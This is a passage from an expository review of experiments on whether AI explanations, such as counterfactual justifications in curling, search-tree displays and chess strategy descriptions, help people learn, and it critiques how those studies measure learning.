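Step 4 assumes that people learn most from the closest comparison. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022) reports some evidence for this from an invented game in which players had to discover which plants made a pack of creatures grow. Players learned better from the closest counterfactuals than from ones selected to be plausible. But the two groups did not differ significantly in identifying which plants mattered, and the group with plausible counterfactuals averaged slightly more right answers (3.2 against 2.9, where guessing would give 2.5). CFJ uses both criteria, looking for the closest outcome among those that a player could plausibly produce by accident.

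### Three groups and four new positions

Silva and colleagues advertised the experiment on mailing lists, and 122 volunteers took part online. Their average age was 26.7, and 77 of them had finished tertiary education. Their average familiarity with curling was 1.18 on a scale from 1 ("never heard of the sport") to 5 ("has curled before").

Everyone first read a tutorial on the parts of the rink and the scoring, and watched a video of teams throwing all their rocks. Four questions then checked that they knew the names and understood the scoring. Only after this did the groups, to which the researchers had assigned people at random, read different things:

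- The shot-only group (41 people) saw the picture of KR-UCT's shot. The text called it a good play for red and gave the 63.56 percent chance of winning.
- The CFJ group (41 people) got the shot with CFJ's justification.
- The "Max" group (40 people) got the shot with a justification from a sabotaged CFJ, which picks the feature with the highest total variance in step 3 instead of the lowest.

The Max group is the clever part of the design. Its justification covered exactly as many features as the real one, but used those least informative about who would win. Any difference between the CFJ and Max groups must therefore come from the content of the justification, not the number of comparisons in it. With only the shot-only group for comparison, CFJ readers could have done better just because extra pictures and numbers made them look harder at the position. The paper would be more useful if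 it included the Max text, because "least informative" could mean that the text was merely uninteresting or that it confused readers.

The test had four new positions, each with the third or fourth rock about to be thrown. Each question showed two possible plays, and people could rate the first as better, the second as better, both as equally good or both as equally bad. In every position, one play would hide the thrown rock behind another rock or use it to hide a rock already there.

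The researchers tried to make sure that hiding the rock was not the obvious choice. In the question they print, yellow can put a rock near the centre of the house or tuck it behind a red rock farther out. The second play is better, but inexperienced players often choose the first. In the training picture, red's rock ends up both in the centre and behind a guard, so a reader could reasonably conclude "aim for the centre" or "hide behind a guard". The printed question is a good test because these two lessons lead to different answers.

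It also differs from the training position, where red hides behind its own guard, because yellow now has to hide behind an opponent's rock. A reader who had learned "line up with your own colour" would miss it. In other questions, the thrown rock may have to hide another rock, which reverses the roles in the training picture. The paper gives only total scores, so we can't tell whether people found those questions harder.

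### The scores

| Group | Rules check (out of 4) | Strategy test (out of 4) | Seconds spent on the strategy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot only | 3.56 | 1.68 | 143 |
| Max | 3.71 | 1.61 | 103 |
| CFJ | 3.68 | 2.83 | 114 |

The three groups did about equally well on the rules check (p = 0.708), as expected, since all had read the same tutorial. On the strategy test, the CFJ group scored 1.15 points more than the shot-only group (p ≈ 0.00001) and 1.22 more than the Max group (p ≈ 0.00002), so chance differences between the groups are not a plausible explanation. The shot-only and Max groups scored about the same (p = 0.827).

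The explanatory effect, measured in shares of correct answers, is 0.71 − 0.42 = 0.29. Silva and colleagues report effect sizes of 0.416 and 0.459 and call them large, but they don't name the statistic. If these were differences in standard deviations, they would be fairly modest. Based on the averages and standard deviations in the paper, the CFJ group scored about 0.9 pooled standard deviations above the shot-only group and 1.0 above Max, which are large differences by the usual conventions. With groups of this size, the true gap between the CFJ and shot-only groups could plausibly be from 0.6 to 1.7 points out of 4.

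The meaning of a score of 1.68 depends on how people guess. Someone who picks among the four answers at random will average 1.0. But most people would probably guess that one of the two plays is better, and choosing between those two answers at random averages 2.0 if one play is always better. The two comparison groups combined averaged about 1.65, which is further below 2.0 than chance would easily explain (p is about 0.007).

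So people without the CFJ text seem to have done worse than they would have by tossing a coin. The most likely reason is that the tempting central shot drew them in, as the researchers had intended. But because there were four answer options, they could also have averaged 1.64 by calling the plays equally good or equally bad about 18 percent of the time and tossing a coin otherwise. A breakdown of the answers by option would settle the matter, but the paper does not give one. It also gives no winning chances for the test plays. If two of them were only a point or two apart, "equally good" would be a sensible answer that earned no credit.

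Some of the CFJ group's advantage may come from avoiding the central shot, which was tempting but bad in these test positions. The gap would probably have been smaller if the wrong play had been merely mediocre. Learning to resist the central shot is a large part of what a beginner needs, so this isn't a flaw, but 0.29 applies only to these four questions and shouldn't be read as a general improvement at curling.

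The standard deviations suggest that the justification worked very well for some readers and hardly at all for others. If all 41 CFJ readers had improved equally, to a 71 percent chance of getting each question right, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about 0.9. The actual figure is 1.36. If half of them had understood the point completely and scored 4, while the other half had learned nothing and scored like the shot-only group, the average would have been 2.84 and the standard deviation about 1.5, which is much closer. This is only a rough reconstruction, and other mixtures would fit too. In the Max group, by contrast, the standard deviation of 1.01 is almost exactly what would result if everyone had the same 40 percent chance on every question.

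The shot-only group took the longest on the test, so extra effort during the test does not explain the CFJ group's success. The researchers excluded people with extreme times, who had probably taken a break, from the timing results only. Silva and colleagues suggest that the shot-only group had to invent a strategy on the spot. The CFJ and Max groups took about equally long, and the researchers suggest they were faster because people who had read a justification either felt confident or gave up and guessed. Given the scores, confidence seems more likely for CFJ and giving up for Max, but the Max group may have been confident and wrong, and the researchers did not ask participants how sure they were.

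### What the readers wrote

Participants could add a written reason to each answer. Two people who knew the rules of curling read all 141 reasons and marked whether each one considered the opponent's reply, mentioned protecting a rock, favoured playing to the centre, or used some other poor strategy. They agreed closely (a kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance) and resolved their disagreements by discussion. The paper does not report whether they knew which group each reason came from.

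| Written reasons that... | Shot only (61 reasons) | Max (28) | CFJ (52) |
|---|---|---|---|
| consider the opponent | 63.9% | 42.9% | 75.0% |
| mention protecting a rock | 37.7% | 25.0% | 73.1% |
| favour playing to the centre | 27.9% | 32.1% | 7.7% |
| use another poor strategy | 23.0% | 35.7% | 25.0% |

This is the best evidence that readers picked up the intended idea rather than some accidental feature of the pictures. Someone who chose the right play because it looked more like the training picture would be unlikely to write that the opponent could not easily remove the rock. The drop in reasons about the centre is also consistent with this. CFJ readers had seen a rock go to the centre, just like everyone else, but very few of them concluded that reaching the centre was the purpose of the shot.

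The percentages count written reasons, not people. Giving a reason was optional, and the CFJ group gave 52 out of a possible 164. Those who wrote reasons may have been the ones who had something to say, and one participant could contribute four. Silva and colleagues conclude that most people in the other groups failed to learn the concept. That may well be right, but optional reasons given for about a third of answers or fewer cannot establish it.

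In the row about the opponent, Silva and colleagues count every reason that mentions protecting a rock as one that considers the opponent, which makes sense because a rock needs protection only from an opponent. When the percentages are converted to counts, 39 of the 52 CFJ reasons consider the opponent, and 38 of those mention protection, so only one considers the opponent in any other way. In the shot-only group, 16 of the 61 reasons do. The justification taught people one strategic idea, which they used nearly every time they considered the opponent, but there is no sign that it made them think more strategically in general.

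Silva and colleagues suggest, based on the Max group's results, that a poor justification might be worse than none. The group wrote half as many reasons as the shot-only group, considered the opponent less often and named more poor strategies. But its test scores were only 0.07 points lower, a difference too small to be meaningful with groups of 40. Evidence that bad explanations can do harm has to come from studies that found a drop in performance.

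### One concept, one justification

A reader could answer all four test questions correctly by remembering only "choose the play where one rock hides another", a sentence that could have come from a beginner's guide. The justification also taught that the rock should touch the tee line and should not cross it. The lesson about touching the line had the largest number attached, a loss of 12 points, but the researchers designed the test around the lesson about the guard, which had a 5. The test therefore did not measure whether readers learned the other two lessons.

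The study also tested only one justification. The p-values indicate that the result would very likely hold up with another 122 people reading the same text. They don't indicate whether CFJ would do as well with a second position, because that depends on how much its justifications vary between positions. The study would have had the same result if CFJ produced a good lesson for only one position in three and the researchers happened to choose one of those. Testing 20 positions with six readers each would have given a much better estimate of how well CFJ works across positions, though with less certainty about any single one.

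Silva and colleagues say they chose the position by hand. They needed one in which the best shot depended on an important concept, and they point out that CFJ can't teach a concept that the training position doesn't involve. They name selecting positions automatically as a next step. In *Learning Curricula for Humans*, Lelis, Nova and colleagues have since tried to derive training material from the way a search program learns to solve puzzles.

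The hand-picked position matters for the paper's boldest claim. The abstract says that, as far as the researchers know, this is the first work to show that a justification system can teach people non-trivial strategies "learned by an algorithm operating in self play". The algorithm did find the shot and estimate its value by playing both sides. But people supplied the candidate shots, the playout policy, the features and the position, and curlers have long known about guards. The paper also acknowledges that KR-UCT did not keep any general strategy from its games. It might be fairer to say that the machine confirmed a piece of human knowledge, quantified it, and picked it out from 17 candidates as relevant to this shot, which is still useful. A stronger case for machine-generated knowledge would need a concept that the curling manuals don't contain, and CFJ could not express one because it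 can only use features that someone has put on its list.

A fourth group of, say, 40 people could have seen the shot with one sentence from a coach: "Red hides its rock behind the guard so that yellow cannot easily remove it." If they had scored 3.5, CFJ would look like an indirect way of giving a tip. If they had scored 2.8 or less, the pictures and numbers would be helping in a way that a plain statement does not. A group with randomly chosen features would also have been informative. Max uses the worst features by CFJ's own measure, so beating it shows that the choice of features matters, but not that minimising variance is a particularly good way to choose them.

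Silva and colleagues also note that their results concern ideas that a single yes-or-no feature can capture, and that a more complex strategy might need a combination of features or one that is not on the list. They don't know whether CFJ could teach experienced curlers anything or whether it would work in other games. In a game without execution error, CFJ would first need another way to collect similar outcomes, such as searching nearby positions.

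The curling result may not hold in other settings. *ACTER* (2024) tested counterfactual explanations on a simulated highway, showing participants car crashes alongside versions in which the driver had acted differently beforehand. Participants studied ten examples and then answered nine questions, and the explanations did not help these non-experts diagnose and correct failures. *ACTER* notes that its task required people to reason about longer chains of events. The curling task was much easier, with one shot, one feature at a time and an effect that readers could see in a picture. It seems plausible that counterfactuals teach well when the lesson fits in one picture and poorly when it is spread over many steps, but two studies that differ in so many ways can't establish that.

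Participants took the test straight after the reading, so it didn't measure whether they remembered the lesson a week later. Silva and colleagues raise the related question of how many of KR-UCT's shots people would have to watch, without any justification, to do as well as the CFJ readers did after one justified shot. This would make a good experiment, because a justification that replaced fifty shots would be a serious teaching tool, while one that replaced three would only save a few minutes.

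The scores cannot show whether readers learned KR-UCT's strategy as well as something about curling in general, although the paper's conclusion describes people as generalising "the strategy used by KR-UCT". Readers only had to choose which play gave the team the better chance of winning, and the paper does not report what KR-UCT would have chosen in the test positions.

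## Test questions that separate learners from guessers

In the curling experiment, people chose the better of two plays. Other studies have used quite different tasks, and a good score means something different in each.

| Task | What a participant does | Score from guessing | What a good score can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better move | Picks one of two moves in a new position | 50% | The person plays better |
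| Predicting the next action | Names the move the system will make | 50% with two options, about 3% with 36 | The person can anticipate the system |
| Predicting behaviour on a changed input | Sees a case and the system's output, then predicts the output after a change | Usually 50% | The person knows which features matter to the system |
| Ranking agents | Puts several systems in order of strength | 1 in 720 for a perfect order of six | The person can tell stronger systems from weaker ones |
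| Finding faults | Marks errors in a displayed search tree | Close to zero | The person can check the system's reasoning |

Two measures of learning can give different results in the same experiment. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports a study in which 124 people watched an agent repeatedly choose which of four quadrants to attack. One group saw no explanations. The others saw maps of what the agent focused on, bar charts of the rewards it expected, or both. At the end, everyone described in writing how the agent worked, and the group with both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than the group with none. Participants had also predicted each of the agent's 14 decisions, but the effect of explanations on those predictions was much less clear. *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence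 process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues) reports that accuracy varied sharply from one decision to the next in every group, and that there was no evidence that any group improved along the way.

### Ten questions about a fork

Suppose a researcher wants to know what beginners learned from the justification of the knight fork. The test has ten new positions with two possible moves each. Readers of the justification average 7.5 correct answers and the control group averages 6. Since guessing alone would give 5, the usual correction is

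$$k = \frac{p - g}{1 - g}$$

where $p$ is the share of correct answers, $g$ is the share expected from guessing, and $k$ estimates the share of answers that people actually knew. For the readers, $k = (0.75 - 0.5)/0.5 = 50$ percent, and for the control group it is 20 percent. This makes sense, because someone who knows five answers and guesses the other five will average 7.5.

The correction for guessing makes the readers' lead look larger, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence, because it stretches the spread of scores by the same factor and leaves the p-value unchanged. It is mainly useful for comparing tests with different numbers of options. A score of 75 percent means that people knew about half of the answers if each question had two options, but about two thirds if it had four.

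The formula is valid only if people either know an answer or guess at random. If they average 3 out of 10, it gives −40 percent, which can't be an amount of knowledge. A clearly negative value usually means that people are following a wrong rule, as the comparison groups in the curling experiment may have done.

The averages of 7.5 and 6 also don't show what the readers learned. Some may have learned to attack two pieces at once, and others only to give check with the knight. If the correct move does both in eight of the ten positions, the two strategies differ only in the other two, where the knight check gains nothing and a quieter move attacks two pieces. Someone who always gives check with the knight will score 8, which is above the readers' average. The readers' whole lead of 1.5 points could come from the eight positions where both strategies work.

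On the two remaining questions, a person who understands forks will score 2 and a person who always gives check will score 0. A guesser will average 1 but get both right a quarter of the time, so two questions are too few to classify an individual. With six such questions, a guesser would get them all right only 1 time in 64.

A large group doesn't fully solve this problem. If 40 readers average 1 out of 2, they may all be guessing, or half may have learned about forks and half about checks. The researcher can tell these cases apart by counting how many people got each score. About 20 people would score 1 if everyone guessed, but nobody would in the mixed group.

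It therefore helps to list the likely wrong lessons before choosing the positions, and to work out how someone who had learned each one would answer. The wrong option should be a move that such a person would find tempting. If it loses the queen, nearly everyone will avoid it, and the question won't show who has learned the strategy. A few easy questions are still useful for checking that people are paying attention.

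Test positions should also vary in how much they resemble the training position. The easiest might show the same fork moved two files to the left. In a harder one, the knight attacks two rooks without giving check, and in the hardest, a pawn attacks two pieces. A reader who only remembers the picture will do well on the first kind and badly on the others. A single total score would hide this, so the researcher should report a score for each kind.

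Luck affects a person's score less on a longer test. If someone would get 75 percent right in the long run, their score will typically differ from that by about 22 percentage points on a four-question test, 14 on a ten-question test and 7 on a forty-question test. A guesser has a 31 percent chance of getting at least 3 out of 4, but only about a 5 percent chance of getting at least 8 out of 10. However, longer tests tire people, and people can also learn the strategy from the test itself. Anderson and colleagues' participants saw the agent's real decision and its explanation after every prediction, so they could use what they learned from one question to answer the next.

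### Predictions with many possible answers

Most board games offer far more than two moves, and predicting an agent's choice can be too hard or too easy to show whether an explanation helped. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues, 2024), 86 people predicted an agent's moves in a four-in-a-row game on a board of 36 squares. Ten people got the first prediction right, three the second, three the third and 80 the fourth. Three out of 86 is roughly what blind guessing would produce, while 80 out of 86 leaves almost no room for an explanation to improve the score. The researchers divided people into eight groups that saw different combinations of explanations, but found no significant differences between the groups when they counted only right and wrong answers.

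They propose giving partial credit based on the agent's own evaluations. Suppose the agent values the move it plays at 0.60 and two other moves at 0.58 and 0.20. Predicting the second-best move gives a loss of only 0.02, while predicting the third gives a loss of 0.40. The researchers can also measure the loss in places on the agent's ranking, which gives losses of 1 and 2 but ignores how close in value the top two moves are.

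Koujalgi and colleagues also turned the rankings into school grades, with an A for any of the agent's top four squares. The second and third predictions then went from too hard to too easy, because most people had named a square that the agent rated highly. Only the first prediction produced a good spread of grades, and it gave the study's only significant difference between groups.

Partial credit rewards people for naming good moves, which makes skill at the game even harder to distinguish from knowledge of the system.

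Scoring predictions by estimated value can fail with Monte Carlo tree search, because the program may not choose the move with the highest estimate. The Gomoku program described earlier chose a move estimated at about 55 percent over one estimated at 100 percent. Someone who wrongly predicted the 100 percent move would have a loss of about −45 points, and so would score better than someone who predicted correctly. Ranking moves by visit count would usually avoid this, since most such programs choose by those counts.

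Two runs of the search can also pick different moves in the same position. If the program plays the same move in six runs out of ten, a person who always predicts that move will be right 60 percent of the time, and nobody can do better. The researcher can run the search repeatedly beforehand and drop positions where the chosen move keeps changing.

### How Hase and Bansal controlled a prediction test

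Hase and Bansal's 2020 experiment is a good model of a controlled prediction test, although it did not involve games. It used one neural network that labelled movie reviews as positive or negative, and another that predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, which gave 39 tests and 2,166 answers in total.

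The study compared five kinds of explanation:

- LIME lists the features that mattered most for one input, with a weight for each.
- Anchor gives a condition under which the network will very probably produce the same output again.
- Prototype shows a similar example that the network has learned to use for comparison.
- Decision Boundary changes the input step by step until the output flips.
- Composite combines the other four.

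In the forward test, people first studied 16 examples with the network's outputs but no explanations, then predicted its output on 16 or 32 new inputs. Next, they studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the output on the same new inputs again.

The test inputs had to be new because some explanations, such as LIME's, show the network's predicted output. In the counterfactual test, people did see explanations while answering, but only for the original input, and they were asked about an altered version. Copying the original output would still work if the alterations rarely changed it, so Hase and Bansal chose alterations that changed the output about half the time.

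They also balanced the questions so that the network was right on half of them. Someone who always gave the true answer would have scored 81 percent on an ordinary sample of reviews and 83 percent on income records, but only 50 percent on the balanced test.

A researcher could do the same in chess by making half of the test positions ones where the program blunders, using a stronger program to identify the blunders. Scores on this test may differ from readers' accuracy in real games, where blunders are less common. Suppose readers predict 90 percent of the program's good moves and 40 percent of its blunders. They would score 65 percent on the balanced test, but 80 percent in ordinary play if the program blunders in one position out of five.

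The table shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, after people saw the explanations. The first two columns combine both kinds of test, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

| Explanation | Movie reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
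| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two figures in bold are statistically significant, with p-values of 0.014 and 0.032. This evidence is not very strong, because with 20 comparisons, about one would fall below 0.05 by chance even if no explanation helped. There were only about four tests for each combination of explanation and data, and the margins of error run from about 8 to 13 points, so the study could easily have missed useful effects. Hase and Bansal calculated these margins by resampling the questions as well as the people, so the margins account for the chance that other questions would have given different results.

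They attribute any improvement to the explanations. However, people also studied the same examples and answered the same questions twice, and no control group did this without explanations. This practice probably had little effect, since several methods produced almost no improvement.

All five methods have positive figures in the counterfactual test, but only two do in the forward test. People could see the explanation while they answered the counterfactual test, but in the forward test they had to remember what they had read, which some said was difficult.

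One question shows how an explanation can help. The network had labelled the original review, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two," as positive. The altered version replaced "sucks" with "bothers", among other changes, but kept "funny" and "moment". LIME gave these two words large positive weights, which suggested that the label would stay positive. With LIME or Prototype, five of six answers were correct, up from three of six.

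In another question, the network had labelled a review of a "bittersweet" film as positive, and Anchor gave that word as the condition for the label. The altered review said "teary" instead, so the condition no longer applied and gave people no information about the new label. After seeing the various explanations, people gave only 7 correct answers out of 13, about what they would get by tossing a coin.

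Researchers still use this design. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies the two-phase comparison to language models that explain their own answers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes an extension of counterfactual tests to text-generation tasks.

Some studies of game-playing agents are less strict about what participants can see while answering. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023), participants judged which of two rewards an agent preferred and could look back at the explanations. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, which used Pacman, a participant wrote that "the graph clearly shows the preference for normal pills". Questions like these partly measure whether people can read a chart.

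### Ranking six altered agents

People who must choose between several systems need to see how the systems differ. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2022) tested this in *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?* by having ten people rank six agents by strength. The agents again played four in a row on 36 squares.

The researchers needed agents whose strength they knew. They trained one neural network until it beat a random player in 98.2 percent of games. They then added random noise to one layer in each of 24 copies, which made the copies worse by varying amounts, and kept five that were spread fairly evenly in strength. All six agents then played each other, with 1,000 games per pair. The best agent won 4,470 of its 5,000 games and the worst won 503.

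Participants had two hours to watch games and study displays of how each agent scored the squares. Two participants ranked all six agents perfectly. To score the others, the researchers added up how many places each agent was from its true rank. The average total was about 4. A random order would average 11.7 and a reversed one would total 18, so participants did far better than guessing.

Most of the errors were in the middle of the ranking. Seven people placed the best agent correctly and seven the worst, but only three placed the third agent correctly and three the fourth. This is understandable, because the third agent had beaten the fourth by just 526 games to 474.

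The true order also depends on how one measures strength. The fourth agent won more games in the tournament than the fifth, but the fifth did better against a random player, winning 81.4 percent of games compared with 73.0 percent for the fourth. A participant who judged agents by how well they punished obvious mistakes might reasonably have ranked the fifth above the fourth.

Dodge and colleagues use these rankings to introduce explanation resolution, the smallest difference between two agents that an explanation lets people see. The term is an analogy with a microscope's resolution. A low-resolution explanation may be enough to tell the best agent from the worst, but telling the third from the fourth requires high resolution.

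The smallest visible difference is a useful idea, but the study doesn't really measure it. As a demonstration, the researchers grouped people by the displays they had used most and calculated each group's average ranking error, which mixes easy comparisons with hard ones. It would be more direct to show people many pairs of agents with known gaps in strength and find the smallest gap at which, say, 75 percent of people choose the stronger agent. If readers of an explanation could do this with a gap of 300 wins and a control group needed 900, the explanation would have helped them see smaller differences.

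Dodge and colleagues had no control group without explanations, so they couldn't tell whether participants learned from the explanations or from seeing who won. The four people who watched many games had an average error of 2, compared with 5.6 for the five who watched fewer games but spent longer on each. Of the two people who ranked perfectly, one watched 34 games and the other kept written records of the results. Both might have done just as well without any explanation. A future study could hide the winners by stopping every game before the end.

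Some other evidence suggests that tests should ask separately about small differences. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition* found that adding a summary of the agent's behaviour to a chart of its rewards did not help overall. In a driving game, however, the combination seemed to help people when the agent only slightly preferred one reward over another.

Altered agents take little effort to make, since researchers have to train only one network. But Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that random noise may not produce the kinds of mistakes that trained systems normally make. An explanation that helps users spot damage from noise might therefore not help them spot a flaw that a network learned in training.

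### Finding faults in a search tree

If people can see the search tree, another kind of test is to ask them to find errors in the system's reasoning. Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, using a strategy game called Tug of War. Two players buy buildings that produce soldiers, who march along two lanes and attack the enemy's bases. The agent searches two rounds ahead. It considers 20 of its own actions and 10 enemy replies in the first round, then 5 actions and 3 replies in the second, which gives up to 3,000 outcomes.

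A chess program knows exactly what position each move leads to. This agent had to learn to predict what would happen next, so its search tree could contain events that the rules forbid. Five people who had developed the agent and its software spent about four hours looking through 13 games that it had lost. They concentrated on moments just before its estimated chance of winning dropped suddenly, and found several flaws:

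- The agent predicted that a damaged base would regain health, which is impossible in this game.
- It predicted that the enemy would have two soldiers of a type that the enemy had no building to produce.
- It continued the search after one of its bases had fallen, and gave itself some chance of winning a game that it had already lost.
- After two nearly identical sequences of actions, it expected to win in different ways, by destroying the enemy's top base in one case and the bottom base in the other.

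After Lam and colleagues found a flaw, they could search for it automatically. A script checked six games that the agent lost for bases that regained health, and found this error just before the defeat in four of them. The error may have contributed to the losses, but the researchers don't report how often it occurred in games that the agent won.

The study shows that experts can find real errors this way. It can't show how many they missed, because nobody had a complete list of the errors. It also had no comparison group that worked without the tree, and the participants knew the agent unusually well.

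Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) addressed some of this in a follow-up, *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*. They recruited 22 students who had played strategy games but had never taken an AI class. Half saw the search tree, while the other half saw only its top layer, which lists possible actions and their estimated values. Both groups watched the same agent make the same moves, so any difference had to come from the display or from chance.

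Participants with the tree made 48 statements that drew on the explanation, compared with 20 from those without it. Nine of the 48 and 4 of the 20 were reports of a possible fault. Ten of the 11 people with the tree made at least one statement about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanation, compared with 5 of the 11 without it. A difference that large would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time.

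The content of the fault reports is more informative than the numbers. People without the tree disagreed with the agent's strategy, for example by asking why it had not spent all its money. Some people with the tree noticed that specific predictions were wrong, such as the number of soldiers the enemy would have. Someone who sees only the value of each action cannot notice such errors.

The counts may be misleading. A bigger display gives people more to comment on, and the researchers did not score whether the comments were accurate. They also counted remarks that the explanation was confusing as fault reports.

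*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) tested whether 65 people could find ten known errors in an agent's search tree. The agent had really made these errors, but the researchers exaggerated those that were too small to notice easily. Participants earned separate credit for marking the right place and for describing what was wrong. Everyone saw the same tree, but about half followed a guided review with questions about what the agent had done, why, and what it should change.

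The researchers measured recall, the share of the ten errors that a person found, and precision, the share of a person's reports that matched one of those errors. Both are necessary because someone who marks everything in the tree will have perfect recall. With the guided review, average recall was 23 percent and average precision was 18 percent. Without it, they were 8 and 12 percent. The scoring may partly explain the low precision. The researchers told participants, "If you think it's a problem, it's a problem," but gave no credit for sensible criticisms that were not on the list.

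Both groups had the tree, so these results are evidence for the guided review. They also show that the task is hard, since people with guidance still missed more than three quarters of the errors, even though some were exaggerated.

Someone can also find an error in one tree without knowing how the agent will behave. A researcher could test whether people can predict its behavior by showing them a new position in which the same error changes the agent's choice. Someone who has understood that the agent's search tree wrongly shows damaged bases recovering should predict that the agent will leave a damaged base undefended. Khanna and colleagues had participants predict the agent's purchases, but only to get them thinking about its reasoning.

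## Help while the explanation is in view, and learning that remains

A test score also depends on what people can see while they answer. If an explanation of a knight fork stays beside the board, a beginner can read the move from it, play it and forget it. The explanation has helped in that case, but the beginner has learned only what they can still do after it is removed.

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, used a four-group design that separates the two. Medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans, with AI help during training, during the later diagnoses, during both or during neither. The same design would work for chess. Suppose beginners practise on ten positions and then take a test on ten others, with these invented scores:

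| | No justifications during the test | Justifications during the test |
|---|---|---|
| No justifications during practice | 60% | 85% |
| Justifications during practice | 62% | 86% |

Assistance adds 25 points here (85 − 60) and learning adds only 2 (62 − 60). A researcher comparing beginners who always had justifications with beginners who never had them would find a 26-point gain and could easily report all of it as learning.

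In the cancer study, novices who had help during training later made more accurate diagnoses without it, although the gain was larger when they still had help. Help can also worsen later performance. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a reading experiment with 168 people in which those who had used an AI and then lost it solved 76 percent of the final problems, compared with 89 percent for those who had never had it.

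A test of learning also needs new questions, since people may remember their old answers. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that participants with less education scored 0.171 standard deviations higher on follow-up questions if they had used an AI in the main task. The paper calls this "carry over" rather than learning, because nobody had to complete a new task that required the same skills. The curling experiment comes much closer to a test of learning because it tested readers on new positions.

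### Chess strategies in words

In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) turn the strategy of the chess program Stockfish into a short text that helps people play better. Stockfish can recommend a move in any position, but a list of all those moves would be far too long to read, so the researchers prune the strategy before putting it into words.

They start with a puzzle, a position in which the solver has to find a few strong moves. In each position, they keep only Stockfish's best move for the solver or its three highest-rated replies for the opponent. If the solver moves three times and the opponent twice, with 35 possible replies each time, a plan covering every reply would contain 2,521 moves, while the pruned plan contains 25.

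OpenAI's language model o3 then receives the position and the pruned tree and writes a description. It needs the tree. In the example the researchers print, o3 recommended an illegal capture when they gave it only the names of the chess ideas involved.

They judge a description by how well someone plays the puzzle with its help. A single line of replies would be a weak test, because a player can do well against one opponent and badly against another. Cui and colleagues illustrate this with a set of rules for noughts and crosses that secures a draw if the opponent starts in the centre but loses if the opponent starts in a corner. Their procedure, Tree-Expanded Puzzle Playing, looks for the replies that the solver handles worst:

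1. The solver makes a move.
2. Stockfish lists the opponent's best replies, up to a chosen number.
3. The solver answers each of them, and Stockfish evaluates the resulting positions.
4. Play continues from the position that is worst for the solver. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the puzzle ends.

If Stockfish lists only one reply in step 2, the test covers only the main line, the sequence Stockfish calculates for when the opponent plays best. With three replies, the test also covers play off the main line.

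The final score is an estimated chance of winning,

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.00368\,c}}$$

where $c$ is the solver's advantage in hundredths of a pawn. An even position scores 0.5, and a position in which the solver is one pawn ahead scores about 0.59.

Thirty university students played 30 puzzles from a children's book on chess tactics. Each student had no description for ten puzzles, the book's solution for another ten and o3's description for the rest. The researchers rotated the three sets, so every puzzle appeared in every condition.

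The researchers could not call students back each time the tree branched, so students gave a move for every position in the pruned tree where it was the solver's turn. The researchers then traced the worst branch and stopped scoring at the first move that was not the best one. This makes the scores slightly generous, because a student who made one mistake had no chance to make a second.

| Description | Up to three replies tested | Main line only |
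|---|---|---|
| None | 0.437 | 0.452 |
| Written by a human (the book) | 0.531 | 0.573 |
| Written by o3 | 0.513 | 0.604 |
| Best possible play | 0.722 | 0.722 |

Both kinds of description helped. With three replies tested, the book's solutions closed about a third of the gap between unaided play and the best possible score, and o3's descriptions closed about a quarter. But on the main line, o3's descriptions helped more.

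However, the description of each puzzle stayed below the board until the player finished. In one puzzle, the book's solution was to give up the queen for a piece, because a knight fork would then win the queen back. The description from o3 gave the same move and fork and added answers to two other replies, but it misidentified a knight as a pawn. A student could copy the first move from either text without learning anything about forks.

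The results therefore measure how much the descriptions helped students while they could see them. Cui and colleagues want descriptions that are "pedagogically useful", but their study gives no evidence that anyone became better at chess. To test for this, they could have given the students a new fork puzzle without any text and compared their results with those of students who had practised on the same puzzles without descriptions.

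The students averaged only 0.604, which is odd given that the answer was on the screen. When o3 played from its own descriptions, it reached the best possible score on the main line, so the texts must have contained the necessary moves. Some students may have misread the chess notation or trusted their own ideas more, and others may not have read the text closely.

The order changed because testing the extra replies lowered the score by 0.091 with o3's descriptions and by only 0.042 with the book's. This is surprising, since o3 had been shown the opponent's three best replies, while the book's solutions mostly gave just the key idea. Perhaps students who had grasped one idea could work out the other replies for themselves, while those with a list of moves lost their place. The o3 texts also left out some branches in longer puzzles. But the two kinds of description differed by only 0.031 on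 the main line and 0.018 with three replies, and scores typically varied by about 0.13 within each condition, so another thirty students might well produce a different order.

### Nutrition advice without the answer

People often learn while doing something else, which researchers call incidental learning. For example, someone may pick up a fact while a colleague helps them with a decision. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested whether AI advice produces incidental learning.

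Participants saw two meals and decided which contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados contain a lot of fat. Participants answered three questions for each of eight facts, all with different meals. The first measured what they already knew, the second came with one of the forms of help, and the third, without help, measured what they had learned. The experiment could therefore measure both assistance and learning.

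The researchers expressed both as a normalized change. If a person's score rises, this is the share of the possible improvement that they achieved:

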